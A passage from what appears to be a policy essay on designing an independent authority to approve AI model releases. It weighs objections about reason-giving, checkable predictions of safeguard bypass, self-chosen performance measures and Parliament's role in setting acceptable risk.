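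A government with a large majority could probably win that vote, so the clause makes the decision visible but doesn't prevent it. No clause can guarantee a record of a private phone call either. But if the Authority changed its mind without new evidence, the reviewers could say so, and the prospect of reappointment can't influence members who serve a single term. If the Authority were purely advisory, the minister wouldn't need to ask it for anything, because the developer could release the model despite the Authority's findings.

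### Objections

A body judged by the reasons it gives may just learn to write convincing ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect much of what AI companies publish to be "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". They would accept an answer only if it named a responsible person, gave a date and included a number that someone else could measure. It would also have to describe a previously used or tested power to stop a project, or admit that nobody had used or tested one. A company could still meet these conditions as a formality. Schuett and colleagues find that fixed rules can also lead to box-ticking.

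The predictions in clause 4 are a better protection, because a wrong prediction is still wrong however well it is written up. Suppose the Authority allows 20 releases a year and says each time that there is a 90% chance that no outside team will bypass the model's safeguards within 90 days. About two of those predictions should fail. If six fail, bad luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of six or more failures is only about 1% if the Authority's estimates are right and the cases are unrelated. The Authority could still protect its record by predicting things that hardly matter, so the reviewers would have to check what it chose to predict. Even a good record on safeguards would be only indirect evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

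People could also object that a body choosing its own measures is judging its own performance, as New Zealand's central bank did when it calculated "underlying" inflation. In the specimen, the Authority chooses the measures, the Institute takes the readings and reviewers appointed by MPs carry out the review. The Authority must also announce in advance what reading will make it act. The main weakness is that the Institute still answers to ministers and would need protection like the Authority's. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one." Most people also cannot check a test of an AI model the way they can compare an inflation figure with prices in the shops.

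The objection is correct that acceptable risk isn't a technical question, which is why Parliament sets the harm level and the examples. But the examples won't cover every case. Suppose they cover viruses and software flaws, and a new model turns out to be extremely good at persuading people to hand over their savings. The Authority would have to decide within weeks, well before Parliament could. In that case it would have goal independence in the weaker sense, until MPs confirmed its decision or added an example that reversed it for the future. A busy Parliament might not do either for years, so clause 6 requires a vote every three years.

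MPs might not agree on any examples. Coalition partners could trade, each accepting a case it dislikes in return for one it wants. If that failed too, the public probably wouldn't have settled what it wants, and Tucker's test would leave the decisions with ministers. An advisory body would then be the better choice, since it could publish its measurements without claiming the authority to decide which risks are acceptable.
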